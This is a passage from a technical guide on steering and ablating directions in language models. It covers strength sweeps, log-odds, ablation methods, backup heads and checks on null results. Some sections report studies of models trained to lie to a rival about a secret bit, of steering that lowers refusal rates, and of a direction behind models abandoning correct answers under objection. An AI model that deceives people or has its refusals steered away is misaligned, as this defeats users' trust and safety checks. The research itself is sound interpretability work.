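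The steering vector is a difference of means. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts with the target concept minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. Steering adds αM(z) to the token's logit, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out. If p(z) is the token's original probability, its steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(y) e^(αM(y))

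where the sum runs over all tokens y. An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose M is 2 for the concept's main word, 1 for a related word and 0 for everything else.

| α | Main word | Related word | Both together | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 12.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 21.9% |
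| 6 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

As α increases, the concept's total probability follows a sigmoid, which starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off. The related word's probability rises and then falls. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the steered output. That average rises with α, so it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than those within it. This leaves a range of α in which the concept's probability is rising but the output isn't yet limited to a few words.

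They also derived the cost of weak steering, measured by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For small α, the increase is approximately

½ α² × (average variance of M)

The damage has no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small α therefore doubles the shift in the logits but quadruples the damage.

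The simplified model has no normalization, so as α grows, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M. In a real transformer, the logits instead come to depend only on the steering vector. Increasing α further then can't make the predictions much worse, so the cross-entropy levels off.

### Where real models departed from the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 12 concepts in eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The cross-entropy curves matched the predictions well, with a U shape around zero and a plateau at large steering strengths. The probabilities of most tokens they tracked also rose and fell as predicted.

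Concept probability followed a sigmoid less consistently. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. They called the prediction "more often true than false." The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and early layers fit the sigmoid worst. When the researchers steered early layers, the tokens that became more probable or came to dominate often had little to do with the concept. At some strengths, the most probable token was a punctuation mark, which led to degenerate text.

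An unexpected bump in a behavior curve is a reason to read the answers at that strength, because the bump may come from the measurement. In one experiment that steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the concept seemed to appear early, fade and then return as the steering got stronger. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the early peak.

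### Log-probabilities move before the text does

A sigmoid in probability is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability to the probability of all other tokens combined. Raising a token's logit by g relative to all the others multiplies its odds by e^g. A token that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 therefore needs a g of about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, to reach even odds.

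| Relative logit gain | Probability | Chance of appearing in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 72% |
| 9.2 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 12 | 94% | Nearly 100% |

At a gain of 3, steering makes the token 20 times as likely, but a researcher who reads 32 answers will probably never see it. With greedy decoding, the change takes even longer to appear, because the model outputs the token only once it is the most probable one. A researcher who measures the log-odds can detect the effect from the start of the sweep.

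A token has more chances to appear in a long answer. If it had a 0.2% chance at each of 256 positions, it would turn up in about 40% of answers. A topic can therefore show up in free text at a lower steering strength than it takes to change a single decision.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this relationship in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model whether it would make statements typical of a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The prompts included up to 128 earlier questions answered in character. The results closely fitted

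log-odds = b + aα + cNˢ

where N is the number of earlier examples, and a, b, c and s are fitted constants. With s below 1, each new example adds less than the one before. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The straight-line effect of α held only within a limited range, up to coefficients of ±3 for some personas and ±1.5 for others.

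The prompt and steering have additive effects on a behavior's log-odds, so how much a given coefficient changes the behavior's probability depends on the prompt. A logit gain of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises 0.01% only to 0.03%. A null result on prompts where the behavior is very unlikely before steering is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. Adding a few examples to the prompt can bring the probability closer to 50%, where the effect of the same steering would be easier to detect.

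The slope of the log-odds also gives a rough estimate of the strength needed to reach even odds. If the log-odds rise by 3 at a relative strength of 0.2, a straight line starting from 1 in 10,000 would reach even odds at about 0.6. The sweep is still needed to test this estimate, because the text may break down first or a plateau may end abruptly.

### A worked sweep: the Eiffel Tower

Louapre's sweep used 50 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The relative strengths and angles below use the typical norm of 15 at the steered layer.

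| α | Relative strength | Turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | Below 18° | No mention of the tower; text almost normal |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 18° to 34° | Mentions increase; fluency and instruction-following drop abruptly around 7 to 9 |
| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Above 34° | Mentions decline; text becomes repetitive, such as "E E E E" |

The decline at high strength does not fit the sigmoid, probably because the logits come to depend only on the steering vector, and the tokens it promotes most directly, such as "lump" and "stalk," are unrelated to the tower. At moderate strengths, later layers can still turn the vector into sentences about the tower. By contrast, the difference-of-means vectors in the theory paper's experiments mostly promoted words related to their concepts.

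The best coefficient depended on how Louapre combined the three scores. At α = 8.5, the averages were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency, which gives a mean of 1.08. The unsteered model scored about 0, 2 and 2, for a mean of 1.33, so ranking by the simple mean would have put no steering first. Louapre instead used the harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero, and 8.5 came out best.

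The average harmonic mean at 8.5 was about 0.45, although three scores of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0 would have a harmonic mean of 1.0. Many individual answers must therefore have failed completely on at least one measure. Some prompts need more strength than others, as the earlier examples at 8 and 11 showed, so a single coefficient leaves some answers unchanged and ruins others. Plotting each prompt's curve, or at least the share of answers that pass all three measures, would show this more clearly than the averages.

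Louapre then tested a coefficient of 8.5 on 400 new prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The harmonic mean was 0.44, almost the same as in the sweep. An unsteered model instructed to mention the tower scored 1.67. Louapre calculated that comparing two groups of 400 answers can detect differences as small as about 0.14 standard deviations. By the same formula, the smallest difference that two groups of 50 can detect is about 0.39 standard deviations, so the sweep couldn't reliably distinguish neighboring coefficients.

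Penalizing repeated tokens and lowering the temperature, which makes sampling favor probable tokens more strongly, improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower. A researcher should fix both settings before the sweep, because they affect the steering strength at which text breaks down.

### Choosing an operating point

The operating point is the layer and strength a researcher selects from the sweep. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength the model can take before its output clearly breaks down. They then suggest choosing the lower strength at which the concept appears most in the output, while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

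Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of this trade-off, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, using nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range the researchers described as arbitrary. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was best preserved between −5 and 5. Steering within that narrower range could still change answers substantially, with one feature raising the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

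The features may appear to share a range partly because the grid was coarse. If the nine strengths were evenly spaced, the next value tested after 5 was 10, so each feature's actual limit could have been anywhere between them. The researchers also estimated the answer probabilities from ten samples per question instead of reading them from the model, which added noise.

Raj set a limit in advance of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on how much accuracy a model could lose on each of three benchmarks: a set of science questions, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and MMLU. A steering strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three. Raj then chose the qualifying strength with the largest effect on the behavior and tested it on new data. Raj made 56 such choices at each limit, one for each combination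 of four models, seven behaviors and two directions.

| Allowed loss | Choices other than zero | Passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average behavioral effect was nearly the same on new data (0.124) as on the data used for selection (0.125). At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 choices kept their effect on behavior, but 15 failed the capability test.

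Random error may explain many of these failures, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is correct on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval includes losses of up to about 1.1 points, so the result fails the 1-point test. Some steering strengths will also pass by luck during selection and then fail on new questions. A researcher who wants a 1-point limit therefore needs many more questions.

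Performance also fell on measures outside the three protected benchmarks. At the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose more at higher relative strengths. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 10.2 points on average, but with only 64 questions, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions.

### Predicting the strength, and fixed grids at deep layers

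Khan and colleagues asked whether researchers could predict the necessary strength without a sweep. They steered with sparse autoencoder features linked to refusal and recorded the smallest tested coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They used the same grid of coefficients throughout, from 0.25 to 20.

| Model and layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Median coefficient among the rest |
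|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | 5 |

At layer 36 of the larger Gemma model, almost half the features seemed ineffective. Khan and colleagues attribute this to their limited grid of coefficients, because a coefficient of −20 substantially reduced refusals. That reduction is weak evidence on its own, because their scoring looked for standard refusal phrases, which broken text also lacks.

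Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of the smaller model from their main analysis because incoherent text disrupted its curves. They attribute this to a higher activation norm, about 188 compared with 75 at layer 22, which they say made the same coefficients 2.5 times as strong. But in their formula, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector directly, so a longer activation would make the intervention relatively weaker. Their explanation works only if the code also multiplied the coefficient by the norm, in which case a coefficient of 3 would have added a vector three times as long as the activation. Without the intervention's strength relative to the activation, readers can't tell whether the code did this. Khan and colleagues recommend calibrating the coefficient grid separately for each layer.

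They predicted the necessary coefficient from how closely a feature's vector aligned with its 50 nearest neighbors in the autoencoder's dictionary. Adding one vector also pushes the activation along similar ones, and if those promote refusal too, a smaller coefficient should be enough. In the Gemma conditions that gave usable curves, the rank correlation between alignment and coefficient ranged from −0.29 to −0.55. It was about −0.2 in Llama and near zero among the features that responded in Qwen3 8B.

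The alignment predicted almost none of the variation in the coefficients' actual values. The alignment can help a researcher decide which features to try first, but it can't replace the sweep.

### Does the useful range narrow in larger models?

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes the strongest version of this claim. It swept the steering coefficient on Gemma 3 models of several sizes, trying to make them give false answers to factual questions. One question asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, and the steering vector came from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. The useful range of strengths ran from where the model answered "owl" to where it failed simple coding questions. This range was smaller in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

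The test used three factual questions, five coding questions and vectors from single pairs of words. False facts may also be a special case. If a small model gives "owl" odds of 1 to 100 and a large one gives it 1 to 100,000, the large model needs a logit gain of 11.5 to reach even odds, while the small one needs 4.6. The large model would therefore need 2.5 times the steering strength even if both responded equally to steering. The author also suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. A commenter reported no clear limit with a different steering method in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

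Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. The Llama 2 refusal study found that steering changed the refusal rate less in larger models, and suggested that their additional computation overwhelms the vector. In Billa's tests on five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average effect on the target's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, but did not rise between the two largest models. The earlier comparison of Qwen3 models found no significant trend after the researchers corrected for strength, layer and measurement.

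Most of these studies measured the size of the effect, which doesn't show how wide the useful range is. To measure that width, divide the strength at which text breaks down by the strength at which the behavior appears, using the best layer in each model and prompts where the behavior is about equally likely before steering. For the Eiffel Tower vector, this ratio was at most about 2. The claim remains unproven until someone compares this ratio across model sizes. Until then, a researcher moving to a larger model should run a new sweep with finer steps.

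## Remove a direction and check that it is gone

Directional ablation has no coefficient to sweep, because it removes the activation's entire component along d, whose size is |h·d|. The table shows how far this rotates the activation for components of different sizes.

| Component along d, as a share of the norm | Turn | Growth of everything else after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.9° | 0.01% |
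| 10% | 5.7° | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17° | 5% |
| 60% | 37° | 25% |

The first row shows what ablating a random direction typically does when activations have 4,096 coordinates. Even removing a component that is 10% of the activation's norm turns the activation by less than 6 degrees, which may leave it on its plateau. Ablating a direction can therefore have no effect, even though adding the same direction at half the activation's norm turns the activation by about 27 degrees and changes the text.

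Ablating a direction can also turn an activation more than adding the direction does. If the component along d is 60% of the activation's norm, ablation turns the activation by 37 degrees. Adding another 20% of the norm along d turns it by only 8 degrees, because much of the added vector makes the activation longer instead of turning it.

Activations are especially likely to have only a small component along a probe's direction, so ablating it may remove little. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. Converting the weights back divides them by the same number, so coordinates that barely vary can dominate the direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this in a small pretrained Mamba model (a design that uses a running state instead of attention) after training it to track whether a string of bits had an odd or even sum. The probe's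 direction carried no more energy, or squared component, than a random direction. Ablating it lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, while removing a larger set of directions destroyed nearly all of the accuracy.

Jiang doesn't interpret a single-direction ablation if the direction carries less than three times the energy of a random one. This rule excludes only the weakest directions. With 4,096 coordinates, a direction can pass with a component of just 2.7% of the vector's norm, and removing that component turns the vector by 1.6 degrees.

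Ablating a random direction is a common control, but the same arithmetic weakens it. If the tested direction has a component of 10% of the norm, ablating a random one removes about a sixth as much, so it would probably do less harm even if direction didn't matter. Jiang therefore also ablated random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.4% in relative terms. Another fair control is to subtract a random vector of length |h·d| at each token.

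### Zero, the mean or another input's value

Directional ablation sets the component along d to zero, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about ablating whole components of a model, and lists several alternatives. Two of them carry over directly to a single direction:

mean ablation: h − (h·d)d + μd

resample ablation: h − (h·d)d + (h′·d)d

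Here μ is the average of h·d over a dataset, and h′ is the activation from another input. A third alternative, optimal ablation, uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

The choice of method matters when activations have a large constant offset along the direction. Suppose activations have a norm of 100, and their component along d averages 42 when the concept is present and 38 when it is absent. The table shows what each method does to an activation whose component is 42.

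| Replacement | New component | Change | Turn | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −42 | 25° | −20 |
| Dataset mean | 40 | −2 | 1° | 0 |
| Value from an input without the concept | 38 | −4 | 2° | −1 |

The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. For a pair of inputs that differ only in the concept, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of their two values, v is the replacement value, and Δ is the other input's value minus this one's. A dose of 1 leaves the input unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two, and −1 gives it the other input's value. Zero ablation overshoots the other input's value by a factor of 20. For the activation at 38, the dose is +20, which exaggerates the absence of the concept.

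Zero and mean ablation delete the same information, because each gives every input the same component along d. Their results differ only by the constant vector μd. If zero ablation changes the behavior and mean ablation doesn't, the behavior depended on the offset, not on the information about the concept.

The massive activations described earlier are an extreme real case. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest one in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 across inputs, with a standard deviation of only 141. Owen and colleagues found that setting such values to zero in Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to 18,441, while setting them to their means left it at 7.26. Massive activations are single coordinates at a few tokens, so a fitted concept direction will rarely have such a large offset.

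The mean used for ablation has to come from positions similar to the one being ablated. Owen and colleagues used separate means for the first token and later ones. If a coordinate is 2,557 at one token in 100 and near zero elsewhere, its overall mean is about 26. Replacing 2,557 with 26 would be almost the same as zero ablation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference when offsets are small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in grammatical judgments. In five model families whose mean activations were near zero, the drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

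Resample ablation instead tests whether the model follows the value along d, because the replacement value may point to the wrong answer. The result depends on which inputs supply the replacements. If we choose those inputs at random from an equal mix of classes, about half the replacements come from the same class as the original and change little. Mean ablation is the best default for a first test of whether the concept's variation along d matters.

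### One layer or all of them

Ablating d at one layer removes only what earlier layers wrote along it. Later layers read the altered stream but can still write along d, so the component at any later layer is the sum of what the layers in between have written there. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyzes this for models trained with the projection in place, where training can push layers to restore the missing information. In an ordinary ablation test, the weights are fixed, so the layers can restore only what they could already write.

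*From Behavior to Mechanism* avoids this problem by taking a direction from layer 40 and removing it at all 80 layers. It did this twice, each time fitting the direction on half of the test items and removing it on the other half. In the first run, 14 items stopped derailing (the paper's term for giving the unwanted response), 9 still derailed, and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped, 5 still derailed, and none started. The direction therefore accounted for much of the behavior but not all of it.

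Ablating at every layer prevents later layers from restoring that exact direction, but it can also cause unrelated damage, because a direction found at layer 40 may represent something else at layer 5. The control has to cover the same layers. If only the all-layer ablation has an effect, measuring h·d at later layers after the single-layer ablation shows whether the direction returns.

The effect of an ablation also depends on which tokens it covers. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction at every token and every layer, the logit difference between the right and wrong answers fell by 71%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas reduced the difference by 18%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had stored a summary of the preceding phrase there, which an ablation limited to emotional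 words would have missed.

### What one direction leaves behind

The estimated direction may be slightly wrong. If its cosine similarity to the true direction is c, ablating it leaves 1 − c² of the true component, which is 19% for c = 0.9 and 75% for c = 0.5. A researcher can estimate c² by fitting the direction separately on two halves of the data and taking the cosine similarity between the two estimates, which is about c² if their errors are unrelated. This similarity was 0.82 in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, so each ablation probably left about 18% of the shared component.

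The activation may also hold a second copy of the information. Jiang gives an example with two coordinates, h = (y, y), where y is a yes-or-no property and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate. The behavior collapses if later layers use the first coordinate, even though the information is still there, but doesn't change if they use the second.

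Jiang found both patterns. In a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets were nested, ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a fresh probe still scored 1.000. In a Mamba model that tracked whether a sum was odd or even, the fresh probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the ablation. The fresh probe came within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of 60 combinations of model, task and training run.

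Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a null result shows whether the model needs the information. That is right, but a drop much larger than a matched control's is still good evidence that the model reads that direction, even if copies of the information exist elsewhere.

For a yes-or-no concept, the difference of means is a better direction to ablate than a probe's weights. In the example it is (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies. In general, removing it gives the two classes the same mean. Any linear score then has the same average in both classes, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can't do better than giving every input the same answer. This holds only at the layer and positions where the means were measured, and only if the estimates are accurate. A nonlinear probe may still detect the concept.

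Iterative nullspace projection removes more than one direction. The researcher fits a probe, projects out its direction, fits a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all these directions while the model runs is a form of concept erasure. When Jiang did this to two small pretrained models, their accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by under 3%. The information was essential for the task, even though it had seemed unimportant after a single-direction ablation.

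The comparison with random directions is necessary because removing many directions does damage by itself. In Jiang's 128-dimensional models, removing more than about 32 random directions hurt performance on the bracket task.

### Compensation by other parts of the model

Behavior can also survive because other components make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might be expected to produce such redundancy.

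*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. In a sentence where John gives a drink to Mary, three attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) help supply the name "Mary". The correct name's logit is 2.57 above the wrong one's. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would predict.

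Such backups are hard to find in the intact model, because ablating one may have no more effect than ablating an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head's effect grew after they removed the original three. This measure scored 0.941 at separating the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

Rushing and Nanda showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that part of the compensation comes from normalization. Ablation usually shortens the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated component supplied 1 of it, and the stream becomes 3% shorter. Normalization then raises the remaining 14 to 14.4, which restores about 40% of the loss. But competing logits grow too,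 so the margin between tokens recovers less. If the correct token's margin over the second-ranked token fell from 3 to 2, normalization raises it only to 2.06, which restores 6% of the loss.

For a single direction, this effect is usually negligible. In the table at the start of this section, removing a component that is 10% of the norm enlarges everything else by 0.5%. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. However, they replaced a neuron's value with its value on an opposite input, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. Normalization could therefore matter more in zero ablation.

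They argue that most apparent compensation isn't a reaction to damage at all. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose λ at these neurons and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

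contribution = b + γλ

A component with a negative γ, which they call a counterweight, already opposes the neuron's signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because they chose components whose weights were linked to words such as "true" and "false", and they tested only one task.

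This account can also explain some backups that seem dormant. If b is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 2 at λ = 0. It seems to have switched on, but it followed the same linear rule throughout.

Release of opposition may not fully explain the backup response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup response grew while another group of heads, which normally suppress copied tokens, nearly stopped suppressing them. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the response, so the response must depend on more than the loss of that input.

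To test for compensation, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding suspected backup components at the outputs they had in the intact model. If the behavior changes much more, those components were compensating. When Gong and colleagues did this to the backup heads they had identified, the margin for the correct name fell sharply.

### An ablation ladder that failed its check

An ablation's effect on behavior means little until a test shows that the ablation works. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports such a test on 116 prompts that the model Minerva-7B answered correctly. Removing the direction of the correct answer's token made the answer disappear on 99 prompts, compared with 3 for a random direction. The model still wrote the right kind of sentence and got only the name wrong.

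*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes an ablation that failed such a test. In its main setup, Gemma 2 9B learned to report a secret bit, stated in the prompt, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Projecting out a truth probe's direction did not change this behavior, but a fresh probe trained on the ablated activations still read the bit perfectly.

The experiment then removed up to eight directions with iterative nullspace projection. The table gives the fresh probe's score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the 95th percentile of scores from 20 fits with shuffled labels, as an estimate of how high a probe could score by luck.

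| Directions removed | Fresh probe, layer 24 | Fresh probe, layer 32 | Luck threshold, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 | 0.581 |

The model told allies the truth on at least 99.8% of trials throughout. At layer 32, removing two or four directions brought the score just below the preset limit of 0.600, but no score at either layer fell below its luck threshold. The paper therefore calls the ablation result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

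That is the right conclusion about whether the model uses the bit. At layer 32, most of the linear signal was gone and the behavior didn't change, which suggests that the model didn't need a perfectly readable copy of the bit there. But a weak signal could still be enough, and later layers might copy the bit from the prompt again. Replacing the entire residual vector at the tested position flipped the answer every time, so the model clearly used something there.

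The ladder also shows how easily the check can mislead. An earlier version found its directions using fewer examples than the activation has coordinates, and removing two of them left a score of 0.727. With 4,000 examples for 3,584 coordinates, removing two left a score of 0.600. Removing eight directions instead of four also raised the score. If the eight included the first four, removing them could not have added information, so the rise probably comes from how the fresh probes were fitted, each on only 420 examples.

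Successful steering doesn't guarantee successful ablation either. Adding a second direction in the same study strongly affected answers, but a fresh probe still scored 0.968 after that direction was removed.

### Three ablations of a capitulation direction

The earlier example of ablating capitulation directions comes from *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). They asked models trivia questions, objected to their correct answers and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. Their direction was the average within-question difference between activations before the model switched and activations before it kept its answer. They called the direction usable only if it scored at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit.

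They then removed the direction at three points in every layer, using separate questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

| Model | Probe score | Questions | Switches before ablation | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
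| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of the probe predicts whether removing its direction has an effect. The three results fit that pattern, but the null result for the smallest model is weaker evidence than the one for Llama. Its interval includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B, which Llama's interval excludes.

Neither null result shows that the model doesn't use information about capitulation. The paper doesn't report training a new probe after the ablation, so copies of that information may have remained. A low probe score could also mean that the direction was imprecise. Each direction came from only 61 to 84 questions, in a space of thousands of dimensions, and ablating a poor estimate leaves most of the true component behind.

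The positive result also lacks a control, because the paper doesn't ablate a random direction in the same model. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, since the ablated model didn't abandon its answers more often. But nearly three quarters of the switches remained after the ablation, so this direction is at most one contributor to the behavior.

### Checks before calling a null result evidence

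1. Choose prompts on which the concept is present, and report h·d at the ablated tokens as a share of the norm. If the resulting turn is only a few degrees, a null result says little.
2. Compare zero ablation with mean ablation, using means from the same token positions.
3. Measure h·d again at later layers. If it returns, repeat the ablation at every layer.
4. Fit the direction on two halves of the data and compare the estimates. A low cosine similarity means that the ablation probably missed much of the true direction.
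5. Train a fresh probe on the ablated activations and test it on new inputs. Its score should fall within the range that shuffled labels produce. If it doesn't, remove more directions or limit the conclusion to the one removed.
6. Use a control that removes the same length, or the same number of directions, at the same layers and tokens.
7. Run the procedure on a direction whose removal should change the output, to show that it can detect an effect.
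8. Hold suspected backups at their original outputs and repeat the ablation.
9. Generate both sets of answers with the same code and numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed more than 10% of their labels, which is larger than many ablation effects.
10. Report a confidence interval and the smallest effect it rules out. An interval that includes a meaningful effect leaves the question open, even if every other check passes.

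## Tell too little strength from a direction the model does not use

Suppose a researcher has swept the steering coefficient and the behavior has hardly changed. Five questions help separate weak steering from a direction the model doesn't use:

1. Was the largest push a substantial fraction of the residual norm?
2. Did the measured behavior have room to change?
3. Does the vector stay much the same when the researcher estimates it again?
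4. Does another vector of the same length change the behavior at the same layer and tokens?
5. Do random vectors of the same length change it as much?

The questions about strength and room to change come first because the sweep already provides the data needed to answer them. The others require new vectors or new runs.

### Strength and room to change

If the largest turn was only a few degrees and the text stayed normal, the researcher should extend the sweep before interpreting anything else. Steering in the opposite direction is no substitute for a wider sweep, although Walsh and Barkett (2026) use it that way in *Representation Without Control*. They studied the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a gain or loss depending on whether it has been settled. They computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the average layer 18 activation for unsettled outcomes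 from the average for settled ones. In 91% of new prompt pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction. They then added the direction, at coefficients from −50 to 150, while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every coefficient.

Walsh and Barkett argue that steering that was too weak should still have lowered wagers when the coefficient was negative. But a push too small to raise wagers is also too small to lower them. The mean wager rose slightly at both coefficients, by 7 francs at 50 and 12 francs at −50, so most of the change is the shared part defined earlier.

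The size of the push is more informative. In the wager prompts, the settled and unsettled versions differed by 137 along the direction, so a coefficient of 150 added about one natural difference. Pairs that differed more along the direction didn't differ more in their wagers (correlation 0.07). Natural shifts of this size seem to have little influence on wagers, so it isn't surprising that the same was true of an artificial one. The effect of a push several times as long is unknown.

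If a model never shows a behavior, the behavior can't become rarer, and a positive push may raise its log-odds considerably before any answer changes. Zero cases in n independent trials only rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials but more than 4% for 66.

Opposite changes in two groups of prompts can cancel. *The Truth Was Never Gone* measured how often models told a rival the truth about a secret bit (0 or 1). In one version of the game, Qwen2.5 14B had to infer the bit. Raising the steering strength from −0.535 to 0.535 of the residual norm produced 84 more truthful answers when the bit was 1 and 35 fewer when it was 0. The vector apparently pushed the model toward answering 1, whether or not that was true. If the two changes had been equal in size, the overall rate of truthful answers would have stayed the same, and the vector would have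 seemed to have no effect.

### Testing the vector itself

If the steering vector has a cosine similarity of c to the direction the model uses, a push of length α moves the activation only cα along that direction. At c = 0.5, the researcher needs twice the coefficient to move it as far, and most of the push is in irrelevant directions. As with ablation, the researcher can detect random error of this kind by estimating the vector separately on two halves of the data and comparing the results.

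High accuracy on held-out trials doesn't rule out that the data fit more than one concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B under 14 system prompts, without changing the model's weights. It trained a new probe for each prompt, using only trials with an ally, whom the model should answer truthfully. On trials with a rival, these probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks true and false backward. A single probe fitted under a fifteenth system prompt scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same trials. Under one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

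With an ally, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so a researcher can't tell from ally trials which of the two a probe has learned. The researcher should therefore re-estimate the vector in situations where such labels differ, as well as on another sample of the same prompts.

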